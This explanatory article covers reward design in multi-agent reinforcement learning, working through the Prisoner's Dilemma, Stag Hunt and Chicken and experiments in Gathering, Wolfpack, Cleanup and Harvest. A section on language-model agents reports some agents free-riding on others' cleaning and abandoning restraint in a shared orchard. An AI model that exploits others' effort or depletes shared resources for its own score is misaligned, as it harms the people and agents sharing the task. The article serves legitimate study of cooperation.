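# Competitive, shared and inequity-averse rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

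## Social dilemmas and the ways a reward can depend on others

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, set by a rule that a designer writes, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect as much as it can over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one world, where each agent's actions affect what the others can get. The designer must then decide whether one agent's reward should depend on how the others are doing, and in which direction. An agent might earn reward for beating the others, for the success of the whole group, or for staying close to equal. Much of the effect of these options on behaviour already appears in games with two players and two moves each, which are simple enough to work out by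 hand.

### Agents, policies and two kinds of reward

An agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what it observes. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual setting for several agents, the Markov game. Each agent sees only part of the world's state, and all the agents act at once. Their joint actions move the world to a new state, and each agent receives its own reward, which depends on the state and on what everybody did. Each agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t so that later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the paper's value, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little more than a third as much as the same reward now.

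The simplest way to train such a group is to let each agent learn as if it were alone, treating the other agents as part of the environment. But this environment changes as the other agents learn. A policy that earned a high reward early in training may earn a low one later because another agent has learned to counter it.

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) links this kind of learning to game theory. If every agent learns independently and the group settles into fixed choices, those choices form a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. A game can also have several equilibria, and which one the agents reach then depends partly on where learning starts. A small table of payoffs is therefore worth studying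 before a large simulation, because it shows where learning could settle.

The extrinsic reward is the one the game itself gives, such as 1 point for an apple. An agent that trains only on its own extrinsic reward is a self-interested learner. A designer can add a second term, the social reward, that depends on how the other agents are doing. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) describe this using interdependence theory, a school of social psychology. The rules of a game define a "given matrix" of payoffs for each player. The player transforms this matrix according to a preference for some distributions of payoff over others, then acts on the result, the "effective matrix". Psychologists have to infer the transformation a person uses, whereas the designer of an artificial agent specifies it.

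The agents learn from the effective matrix, but researchers usually judge the group by the given matrix, adding up all the agents' extrinsic rewards over an episode to get the collective return. Agents can therefore score well on the reward they learn from while most of the apples go to waste.

The choice of social reward also matters for brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that would learn as the brain does and run on an innate reward function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes that the source code of such a system would contain a slot for the reward function, that programmers could put whatever they liked in it, and that this is by far their most important point of intervention. Byrnes takes ideas from human innate drives, some of which concern how others fare in absolute terms. "Sympathy Reward" is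 positive when a friend feels pleasure and negative when the friend feels displeasure, and "Schadenfreude Reward" reverses these signs for enemies. Status-seeking instead concerns who stands above whom. Byrnes would keep sympathy and leave out schadenfreude and status-seeking, but it is uncertain whether drives can be selected so cleanly. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, from Byrnes's introductory series, argues that the circuits behind compassion and schadenfreude are separable but allows that other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate. The designer therefore needs to know what a reward for others' absolute welfare does, what a reward for relative standing does, and whether all relative rewards produce rivalry.

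### Three small games

A matrix game is a Markov game shrunk to a single state. Two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect, and a table gives the payoffs. Four letters cover the symmetric case. R is the reward each agent gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. When one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues count such a game as a social dilemma when it satisfies these inequalities:

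- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator.
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being the sucker.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024) explain in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* that the third condition prevents two agents who meet repeatedly from doing better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily.

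*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) treats greed and fear as differences between payoffs rather than as emotions. Greed is T − R, what an agent gains by defecting on a cooperator. Fear is P − S, what it loses by cooperating with a defector. The paper also defines the value of exchange, R − P, as how much better off each agent is when both cooperate than when both defect. Every social reward works by changing these three differences.

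With the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use, the three classic dilemmas look like this:

| Game | R | T | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria in fixed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | one cooperates, the other defects |

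In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent earns more by defecting whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so defection is the dominant strategy. Both agents defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating gives up 1 point and gives the other agent 3 more, whichever move the other makes. Fatima and colleagues describe such games as donation games, in which a cooperator gives up c to give the partner a larger benefit b. Here c is 1 and b is 3, with one extra point added to every payoff. Most of the thresholds below follow from these values of b and c.

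In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can forage for mushrooms alone. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who hunts, but a hunter whose partner forages does badly, so the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the partner rather than greed. If an agent believes its partner will hunt with probability p, cooperating (hunting) earns 4p on average and defecting (foraging) earns 3p + (1 − p), so cooperating earns more only when p is above one half. Peysakhovich and Lerer use this kind of threshold to explain where learners end up. If both agents start above it, each sees the other cooperate and grows more confident, and they reach mutual cooperation. If both start below it, they reach mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium because an agent that switches alone does worse. The set of starting points from which learning leads to an equilibrium is its basin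 of attraction, and changing the reward can enlarge or shrink a basin without removing the equilibrium.

Chicken is the reverse case, with greed but no fear. An agent does best by defecting against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so an agent does better to cooperate if the other is sure to defect. The equilibria are unequal, with a reward of 4 for one agent and 1 for the other.

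Researchers have disagreed about whether all three deserve the name. Fatima and colleagues recount that the psychologist Robyn Dawes originally required defection to be a dominant strategy, which only the Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies. A later and looser definition by Liebrand asks that cooperation not be dominant and that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and it admits exactly these three orderings of payoffs. The looser definition is the useful one here, since a social reward often turns one of the three games into another. (It also carries over to the sequential social dilemmas of the next section, where whole learned policies replace the two moves.)

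### The family of rewards

Write r_i for an agent's own extrinsic reward and r_j for the other agent's. These are the rewards that the rest of the discussion needs:

- Self-interested: r_i
- Competitive: r_i − k·r_j, with k above 0
- Shared: (r_i + r_j)/2
- Prosocial: (1 − a)·r_i + a·r_j, with a between 0 and 1
- Inequity-averse: r_i − α·max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β·max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Most of these rewards resemble preferences studied earlier in humans. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* sorts preferences that depend only on payoffs into altruism, spite, efficiency (a preference for a large total, however people divide it) and inequity aversion. Competitive reward corresponds to spite, prosocial reward to altruism and shared reward to efficiency.

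The competitive weight k sets how much an agent's reward falls for each point the other agent earns. At k = 1, the agent's reward is its lead, r_i − r_j, so the two agents' rewards add up to zero and one can gain only at the other's expense. For k between 0 and 1, the rewards add up to (1 − k)(r_i + r_j), which increases with the agents' combined points, so they still have some common interest.

Shared reward gives both agents the same number. It is also the prosocial reward at a = 0.5, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call fully prosocial; an agent with a = 0 is perfectly selfish and one with a = 1 is selfless. They mostly avoid weights above 0.5, sensibly, because an agent with a weight up to 0.5 gives up its own points only when the total rises, while one with a higher weight may do so even when the total falls. At a = 0.8, for instance, an agent's prosocial reward does not change if it loses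 4 points and the other gains 1.

The inequity-averse formula comes from two economists, Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, who wanted one model to explain why people in experiments drive hard bargains in competitive markets and yet share fairly evenly when two people bargain face to face. Only one of the two penalties is ever active. When the agent is behind, it loses α for every point of the gap, and when it is ahead, it loses β for every point. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, carried the formula over to reinforcement learning and offer "envy" and "guilt" as colloquial names for the two terms. (With more than two agents the penalties average over all the others, and in games of many steps the comparison runs over smoothed reward histories.)

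Fehr and Schmidt require β, the weight on being ahead, to stay below 1. At β = 1, a person who is ahead would throw away a dollar just to narrow the lead, which they found very implausible. At β = 0.5, the same person is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on α, the weight on being behind, but they assume it is at least as large as β because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. With α = 4, someone who is behind will pay a dollar to make the other person lose 1.25 dollars.

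### One Prisoner's Dilemma under five rewards

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, T = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, and let both agents learn from the same kind of reward. Each row of this table is an effective matrix, from the point of view of one agent:

| Reward | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | defection dominates |
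| Competitive, k = 1 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 | defection dominates |
| Shared | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | cooperation dominates |
| Prosocial | 3 | 4a | 4 − 4a | 1 | cooperation dominates from a = 0.25 |
| Inequity-averse | 3 | −4α | 4 − 4β | 1 | two equilibria from β = 0.25 |

The competitive row is the least favourable to cooperation. Two cooperators get 3 each, so neither has a lead and their effective payoff is 0. Two defectors get 1 each, and their effective payoff is also 0, so the agents have no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The incentive to defect is also stronger. A self-interested agent loses 1 point by cooperating, while an agent with competitive weight k loses 1 + 3k, because cooperating gives its rival 3 points. At k = 1, greed and fear both rise from 1 to 4.

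With k = 1, the game is strictly no longer a social dilemma, since R > P fails. McKee and colleagues distinguish games of pure conflict, such as Go, and games of pure common interest, such as the cooperative card game Hanabi, from mixed-motive games, where interests partly align and partly clash. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, and a competitive reward with k = 1 turns it into one of pure conflict. Each agent could still earn 2 more points if both cooperated than if both defected, but the reward they learn from gives them no reason to do so. If k rises above 1, mutual cooperation yields less of that reward than mutual defection, even though it still earns both agents more points.

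At the opposite extreme, shared reward gives both agents in the same game the average payoff. This is 3 when both cooperate, 2 when one does and 1 when neither does, so each additional cooperator raises it by 1. The agents' interests no longer conflict, at least in principle, but in a longer game an agent still has to work out which of its many actions raised the average.

Under a prosocial reward that puts weight a on the partner's points and 1 − a on the agent's own, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1 − a and raises it by 3a, because the agent gives up 1 point and its partner gains 3. The agent therefore does better by cooperating when a is above 0.25, and the two moves tie at exactly 0.25. This threshold is low because the partner gains much more than the agent gives up. In general, if the agent gives up c points and its partner gains b, the threshold is c/(b + c). If the partner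 gained only 1.5 points for each point the agent gave up, the threshold would be 0.4. The threshold approaches 0.5 as b falls toward c, but stays below 0.5 as long as cooperation increases the total.

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, rewrites the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma in the same way, except that the formula keeps the agent's own payoff at full weight and adds the other's payoff times an altruism parameter. The cutoff for this game is 1/3 on that scale, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.25 on the other's payoff and 0.75 on the agent's own. Thresholds from different papers are therefore not always directly comparable. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) derives altruism thresholds for the same three classic games from the logarithms of the payoffs, and no simple rule converts them into the thresholds given here.

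Greed disappears once a reaches (T − R)/(T − S), and fear disappears once it reaches (P − S)/(T − S). This game has a single threshold only because both fractions happen to equal 1/4. If P rises from 1 to 2, which makes mutual defection less bad, the second fraction becomes 1/2 while the first stays at 1/4. A prosocial agent with a = 0.4 then has no temptation to exploit a cooperator but still does better by defecting against a defector, so it is playing a Stag Hunt. If greed is larger than fear, fear disappears first, and the game between the two thresholds is Chicken.

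Inequity aversion produces a Stag Hunt even when greed and fear are equal, because it penalizes only unequal outcomes. Mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection is still worth 1. A lone defector gets 4 points but leads by 4, so guilt cuts its reward to 4 − 4β. Once β reaches 0.25, this is no better than 3, so the greed is gone and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The fear remains, because an agent whose partner defects still does better by defecting, which gives it 1. If it cooperates, it gets 0 and falls 4 points behind, so envy lowers its reward to −4α, which is below 1 for any positive α.

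Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium at every setting of the two weights, and whether the agents avoid it depends on what they expect of each other. As in the Stag Hunt, there is a belief threshold. When β is above 0.25, an inequity-averse agent does better by cooperating only if it thinks the probability that its partner will cooperate is above (1 + 4α)/(4α + 4β). For β = 0.5, this threshold is one half with no envy (α = 0), three quarters with α = 0.5, and five sixths with α = 1, so a more envious agent needs more confidence in its partner to cooperate. Under Fehr and Schmidt's limits, with β below 1 and α no smaller than β, the threshold is always above 5/8, so two agents who each give the other a 50% chance of cooperating will both defect.

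Envy alone (β = 0) does not make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, because a lone defector still keeps its full 4 points. Raising α only lowers the lone cooperator's reward. In Chicken this is harmful, because the lone cooperator gets 1 point and trails by 3, so any α above 1/3 pushes its reward below the 0 it would get from mutual defection. This adds fear to a game that had none and turns Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Envy could help only through something these tables leave out, such as the power to fine a defector, which Hughes and colleagues gave their agents.

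### A Stag Hunt under competitive reward

The Stag Hunt is a better test of the damage a competitive reward does than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because self-interested agents can cooperate in the Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they defect anyway, so the damage may seem limited.

A Stag Hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 can become a Prisoner's Dilemma if both agents receive the reward r_i − k·r_j. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4 − 4k to each agent, while defecting on a cooperator is still worth 3, because the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation, the best outcome for two selfish agents in the original game, therefore remains an equilibrium only if k is at most 0.25. Above that, an agent does better by defecting, which reduces its own payoff from 4 to 3 but its partner's from 4 to 0. Mutual defection is worth 1 − k and cooperating alone is worth −3k, so for any k between 0.25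 and 1 the rewards satisfy all the inequalities that define a Prisoner's Dilemma.

An agent with a competitive weight of 0.25 still values a point for itself four times as much as a point taken from the other agent, so it is not extremely spiteful. Smaller weights also make cooperation harder, well before the cooperative equilibrium disappears. For an agent with competitive weight k to cooperate, it must believe that its partner will cooperate with a probability of at least (1 + 2k)/(2 − 2k). This threshold is one half for a self-interested agent (k = 0), two thirds at k = 0.1 and seven eighths at k = 0.2. Learners with a small competitive weight may therefore never cooperate, even though cooperation is still an equilibrium.

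In the same Stag Hunt, inequity aversion does not penalise two cooperators, because their outcomes are equal, so mutual cooperation keeps its full value of 4. A lone defector gets 3 − 3β, which is at most 3, so cooperation remains an equilibrium for all α, β ≥ 0. Both this reward and the previous one are relative, in that they compare the agent's outcome with the other's, but only the previous one can remove the cooperative equilibrium, and it does so at a modest weight.

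The inequity-averse formula can also express prosocial and competitive rewards if its weights may be negative, so that a penalty can become a bonus. Setting β = a and α = −a gives exactly the prosocial reward. Setting β = −α, with α positive, gives (1 + α)·r_i − α·r_j, which is the competitive reward with k = α/(1 + α), up to a change of scale that does not affect what the agent learns to prefer. Competitive and inequity-averse rewards both penalize being behind, but the competitive reward adds a bonus for being ahead, while the inequity-averse reward penalizes it when β is positive. A competitive reward therefore falls whenever the other agent gains, whereas an inequity-averse reward falls with the other's gain only while the agent is behind, and rises with it when the agent is ahead and β is positive.

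Fehr and Schmidt ruled out negative values of β. They believed that some people enjoy being better off than others, but argued that such people would have virtually no effect on the equilibria in the experiments they were modelling. That argument does not extend to agents in general. In the Stag Hunt above, cooperation stops being an equilibrium once β falls below −1/3, which corresponds to k = 0.25 for a competitive agent.

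So whether a relative reward is competitive depends largely on the sign of β. But the size of α matters even when there is no bonus for being ahead. In this Stag Hunt, an agent with α = 1 and β = 0 will cooperate only if it expects its partner to cooperate with a probability of at least 0.8, whereas a self-interested agent needs only 0.5. The threshold is higher because an agent that hunts the stag alone gets nothing and is also penalized for being three points behind.

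## What self-interested learners do when cooperation takes many steps

In a matrix game, an agent cooperates by choosing the move called "cooperate". In a longer game, cooperation and defection both take many steps, which the agent has to learn. An agent in an orchard might learn where apples grow and when to hold back so that it can share the orchard peacefully, or it might learn to find its rivals and drive them off. In 2017 Leibo and colleagues proposed treating cooperation and defection in such games as properties of whole policies, and they trained self-interested learners to see which kind would emerge. In one of their games, where each apple earned 1 point, the agents learned to be peaceful in some worlds and to attack constantly in others.

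### From a long game to a payoff table

A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game and two sets of policies, one that counts as cooperating and one that counts as defecting. A policy can be more or less cooperative, so researchers pick a behaviour they can measure, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two cut-offs on it. Policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperating, policies above the higher one count as defecting, and anything in between belongs to neither set. Leibo and colleagues then fill in a payoff table by experiment:

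1. Train pairs of agents in different versions of the game, some of which encourage the behaviour and some of which discourage it.
2. Put the resulting policies into the cooperating set or the defecting set.
3. Draw policies from both sets and let them play an episode in every combination: two cooperators, two defectors, and one of each.
4. Repeat with new draws until the average returns settle.

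These averages are the R, P, S and T of an empirical payoff matrix. If they satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma in a matrix game, the multi-step game is a sequential social dilemma. The matrix describes two agents who each pick a finished policy and stick to it. It leaves out how hard each policy is to learn, which turned out to matter a great deal.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues' two games run on a grid for 1,000 steps per episode. Each agent can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam. It learns with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to explore. The networks were tiny by today's standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units.

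In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and an eaten apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a set time. Removing a rival gives no points, so an agent gains from it only if the rival's absence leaves it more apples. Leibo and colleagues varied the regrowth delay and the removal time, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and counted how often they fired while both were on the map. Agents fired often when apples grew back slowly and removals lasted long, and less when apples were plentiful and removals were short. These differences mostly appeared early in training. When further training changed the firing rate, it almost always increased it.

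When apples grow back faster than an agent can eat them, the agent has no reason to attack a rival, because the rival doesn't reduce how much it can eat. When apples are scarce, every apple the rival eats is a loss to the agent, and hitting the rival twice gives the agent a period alone with the whole supply.

Most of the settings that qualified as dilemmas had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed motivates aggression because an aggressive agent has a chance to take all the apples. Fear also motivates it, because a peaceful agent paired with an aggressive one keeps getting removed and never has the orchard to itself. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone.

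In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance of the prey, called the capture radius, receives a reward. Each wolf gets more if both are there, on the idea that two wolves can protect the carcass from scavengers. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the capture radius was wider. Some met up first and then went after the prey together. In other cases, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before touching it. Depending on the settings, the empirical matrix was a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Chicken.

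The wolves had no social reward either. Each received a larger reward when its partner was near, so even a purely self-interested wolf had a reason to wait for it. A designer who controls a game's rules can therefore sometimes get agents to cooperate without making any agent's reward depend on another's. Often, though, the designer controls only the agents and can't change the rules.

### Which policy is harder to learn

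When Leibo and colleagues gave agents larger networks, the agents became more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The payoff matrix therefore doesn't settle everything, since it would predict the same response in both games wherever both are Prisoner's Dilemmas. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a plain-language account of the same experiments, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) add that agents with larger networks attacked more in Gathering however scarce the apples were.

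"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" explains these results by proposing that a larger network helps an agent learn whichever policy is more complicated. In Gathering, that policy is defection, because hitting a moving rival twice takes pursuit and aim, while an agent can collect apples and almost ignore the other agent. In Wolfpack, it is cooperation, because hunting as a pack requires a wolf to pay attention to its partner, which a lone hunter can ignore. The paper infers difficulty from what each policy requires and does not measure it separately, but the explanation fits the results in both games, and the payoff matrix cannot explain why they differ.

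More patient agents defected more in both games. In Gathering the reason is fairly clear, since an agent that fires now collects its extra apples later. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away is worth 78% of an apple now, but with a factor of 0.9 it is worth only 7%, so an impatient agent has little reason to spend time on an attack. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to attack. Leibo and colleagues do not explain the result in Wolfpack, where one might have expected the opposite, since waiting for a partner also means giving up a reward now for a larger one later.

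A larger store of past experience to train on instead reduced defection in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering, extra experience of the other agent helps more with dodging than with aiming, and that in Wolfpack it helps the wolves coordinate.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Gathering and Wolfpack have two players. Much of the later work uses two games for larger groups, which Hughes and colleagues chose to test inequity-averse agents on two broad types of dilemma. In a public goods dilemma, someone must make a sacrifice to produce what everybody enjoys. In a commons dilemma, each agent gains by taking from a shared resource that overuse destroys.

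Cleanup is the public goods game. Five agents eat apples, worth 1 point each, in a field watered by a river some distance away. On each step, waste appears in the river with probability one half, until it covers 40% of the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and they stop growing when it reaches 40%. Each episode starts at that level, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but it earns nothing for this, and while it is at the river the others can eat the apples.

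In Harvest, the commons game, apples grow back only where other apples are still hanging nearby. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an apple regrows in an empty spot with probability 0.05 per step if there are three or more apples within two squares, so it takes about 20 steps on average. With two apples nearby the average wait is 50 steps, and with one it is 200. With none, the spot stays empty until the episode ends. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains 1 point and destroys the patch for everyone, but if it leaves the apple, another agent may well eat it.

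In both games agents can also fire a beam at each other. An agent hit by it loses 50 points, and the agent that fires it loses 1. Later versions change such details, so scores from different versions of Cleanup are not comparable. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for example, agents also lose a point each time they fire the cleaning beam.

With five agents and two kinds of policy, a full payoff table would need 32 entries. A Schelling diagram, which takes its name from the economist Thomas Schelling, needs only two curves. The horizontal axis is the number of other agents who cooperate. One curve gives the average return of an agent that cooperates alongside them, and the other gives the return of an agent that defects. For the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, the cooperation curve runs from 0 to 3 and the defection curve from 1 to 4. The gap between the curves at the left end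 is fear, and the gap at the right end is greed. A game is a dilemma if the defection curve is higher at one end or both, while everyone still does better when all cooperate than when all defect. (Universal cooperation must also beat being exploited by defectors.)

To draw these curves, Hughes and colleagues needed agents that reliably cooperated or defected. In Harvest, they prevented some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they took the cleaning beam away from some agents and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage them to clean. With these policies, both games satisfied the conditions for a dilemma.

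Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of these and other games, obtained their policies differently, by training cooperators on a common reward and defectors on individual reward. In their Clean Up, the motive to defect is greed, because at least three agents have to clean before apples grow, and once enough of them do, an agent that never cleans earns more. In their open version of Harvest, the motive is fear. An agent does better by cooperating if everyone else cooperates, as in a Stag Hunt, but a single defector is enough to do severe damage, because it takes the last apple in a patch while the cooperators have learned to hold back. A Schelling diagram therefore depends on the policies the researcher chooses as well as on the game.

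Self-interested learners fail to reach a good outcome for the group in both games. Hughes and colleagues found this with their baseline agents, and *SocialJax* repeats the result with a newer learning algorithm. In Clean Up, agents trained on their own reward had an average return of 0, against 970 for agents with a common reward. In the open Harvest, they got 67 against 420, and they left fewer than one apple on the map, compared with about 24 for the common-reward agents.

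Self-interested agents end up with zero reward in Clean Up because they learn to stay in the apple field instead of cleaning the river. If some agents happen to clean early in training, the resulting apples go mostly to whoever is in the field, which reinforces staying there. As more agents learn to stay, waste builds up in the river until no apples grow and there is no reward left to learn from.

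Failing to cooperate does less harm in other games in the same suite. In Coop Mining, agents can work together to mine gold, but an agent that fails to cooperate can still mine iron, which is worth less. Self-interested learners in this game got about 60% of the reward that agents with a common reward got.

### How a commons collapses and recovers

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) followed twelve self-interested learners through training in an earlier version of Harvest, showing how the failure develops as final scores cannot. The important difference from the later version is that the beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps and takes no points from anyone.

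A single agent, alone on a small map, learned to harvest sustainably. It had good reason to, since any apple it left would still be there later. Twelve agents on a larger map went through three phases:

- **Naivety**, up to about episode 900. The agents started by wandering at random and eating whatever they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and the agents soon stopped using the beam because it brought them nothing.
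- **Tragedy**, up to about episode 1,500. Each agent had become good at finding and eating apples, and together they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.
- **Maturity**, from then on. Once apples were scarce, agents discovered that removing a rival left more for them. They fired more and more, eventually even when apples were fairly abundant, and the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

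In the second phase, every agent learned competently from its own reward, and this made all of them worse off. The recovery came from fighting rather than restraint. Agents in time-out cannot eat, so the fighting reduced the number of harvesters to what the orchard could support. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended.

Aggression therefore protected the resource, although no agent was rewarded for protecting it. The Schelling diagram from late in training showed that an agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to use it. But the group's average return was highest when seven agents did not use it.

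The beam also let agents turn parts of the commons into private property. In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It kept the others out of a small territory, harvested there sustainably and earned more than they did, while they depleted most of the rest of the map. When all twelve could fire, returns became more unequal on maps where walls left regions with a single entrance. These regions were easy to defend, so the first agent to learn how to exclude others could keep most of the apples for a long time. On a map where one region was also richer than the others, the other agents never caught up.

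Self-interested learners in Harvest cannot recover this way. An agent loses a point when it fines another, and the target can keep eating, so fining can benefit the agent only if it eventually changes the target's behaviour.

### Language-model agents in the same games

All these agents learned from scratch by trial and error, and Leibo and colleagues present theirs as a model of habit rather than deliberation. Agents that can read the rules and reason about them might avoid the trap. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in extended versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Five copies of a model played together for five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. The agents could not communicate, but each could carry its own notes from one trial to the next.

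The instructions told each agent that only the apples it ate itself would count. They also said that cleaning the river helps everyone and that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial. The agents still had to discover details, such as which combinations of tools clear which kinds of waste and how much reward each kind of apple gives. Any failure to cooperate was therefore not due to ignorance of how the resource works.

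In the Cleanup game, almost every model's teams ended up with fewer agents doing most of the cleaning. This could be a sensible division of labour or free-riding, so Guo, Fang and colleagues also measured the total amount cleaned. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept both their cleaning and their returns high, which suggests specialisation. Teams of four other models, including GPT-6-Sol, cleaned less and earned less in later trials. One GPT-6-Sol agent noted that it had eaten 44 apples in a trial in which it cleared no waste, up from 12 in the trial before. Another agent concluded, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Self-interested learners discover the same thing through trial and error, though the result here was milder, since the teams did not stop cleaning altogether.

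In the Harvest game, no model's team kept the orchard alive for a full trial. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest. After the first trial, one of its agents resolved never to take the last three apples of a patch, and the orchard lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, it died sooner again because nearly all the agents decided that saving apples was pointless when the others, which were copies of the same model, would eat them. Claude agents still scored 13.5 points each on average, against 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8 and 9.5 for the rest, but part of that lead came from picking apples at the ripeness that earned the most points.

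The researchers also tested a mixed team, with one agent from each of five models, including Claude Opus 5.5. In Cleanup, the Claude agent kept cleaning even after it noticed that another agent never did. The mixed team ate more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But the Claude agent earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the agents that cleaned least gained the most. In Harvest, the Claude agent gave up on restraint, writing that leaving apples to regrow was "futile" and that it should eat fast.

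The small games of the previous section predict this difference fairly well. Guo, Fang and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for both games using GPT-6-Luna agents, some instructed to care about the group and others to care only about their own score. In Cleanup there was greed but no fear, because a lone cleaner earns more than an agent in a team where nobody cleans. This matches Chicken, which has unequal equilibria. In Harvest, defecting paid more however many others cooperated, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

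These results come from only three configurations of each game. The models are also not strictly self-interested learners, since nobody trained them using the apples they collected as reward. They kept any dispositions from earlier training, which may be why models with the same instructions behaved so differently.

Other experiments also show that a commons is fragile. In the shared fishery of *Social Priors* (2026), no group of five lasted twelve months when one agent was replaced with a model trained to be antisocial, although the other four could sustain the stock on their own.

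The evidence on public goods games is more mixed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in them. But *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that groups of language models do not reduce their contributions over the rounds as human groups do. Letting agents pay to punish each other raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. So language models may not fail in the way people or simple learners do, and the same remedies may not work.

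Group size also matters. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies for simple repeated games, with instructions to be either selfish or collective. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude chosen by users who earned more. Of these studies, this is the closest to training on self-interested reward, because choices spread based only on the individual's own payoff. On a scale from 0% for the worst possible group outcome to 100% for the best, groups of four reached 65% in a public goods game and 91% in a commons game, while groups of 64 reached 4% and 15%.

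Willis and colleagues think small groups do better because some of them, by chance, consist entirely of collective agents. These groups earn so much that other users copy them, even though a collective agent in a mixed group usually earns less than a selfish one. A group of 64 is very unlikely to be all collective by chance.

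## What competitive rewards teach

In Gathering and Harvest, an agent gained from a rival's absence only because that left more apples to eat. A competitive reward makes the rival's loss valuable in itself. The effect of this change is clearest when the world stays fixed and only the reward varies, as in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2017). The agents played the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles and score by getting it past each other.

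### Pong under nine rewards

Tampuu and colleagues gave each paddle in Pong its own deep Q-network, which took the screen as input and chose to move up, move down, stay still or serve. They varied the reward for scoring, ρ, from +1 to −1, while a player that let the ball past always lost 1 point. At ρ = 1 this is ordinary, zero-sum Pong. At ρ = −1 both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out.

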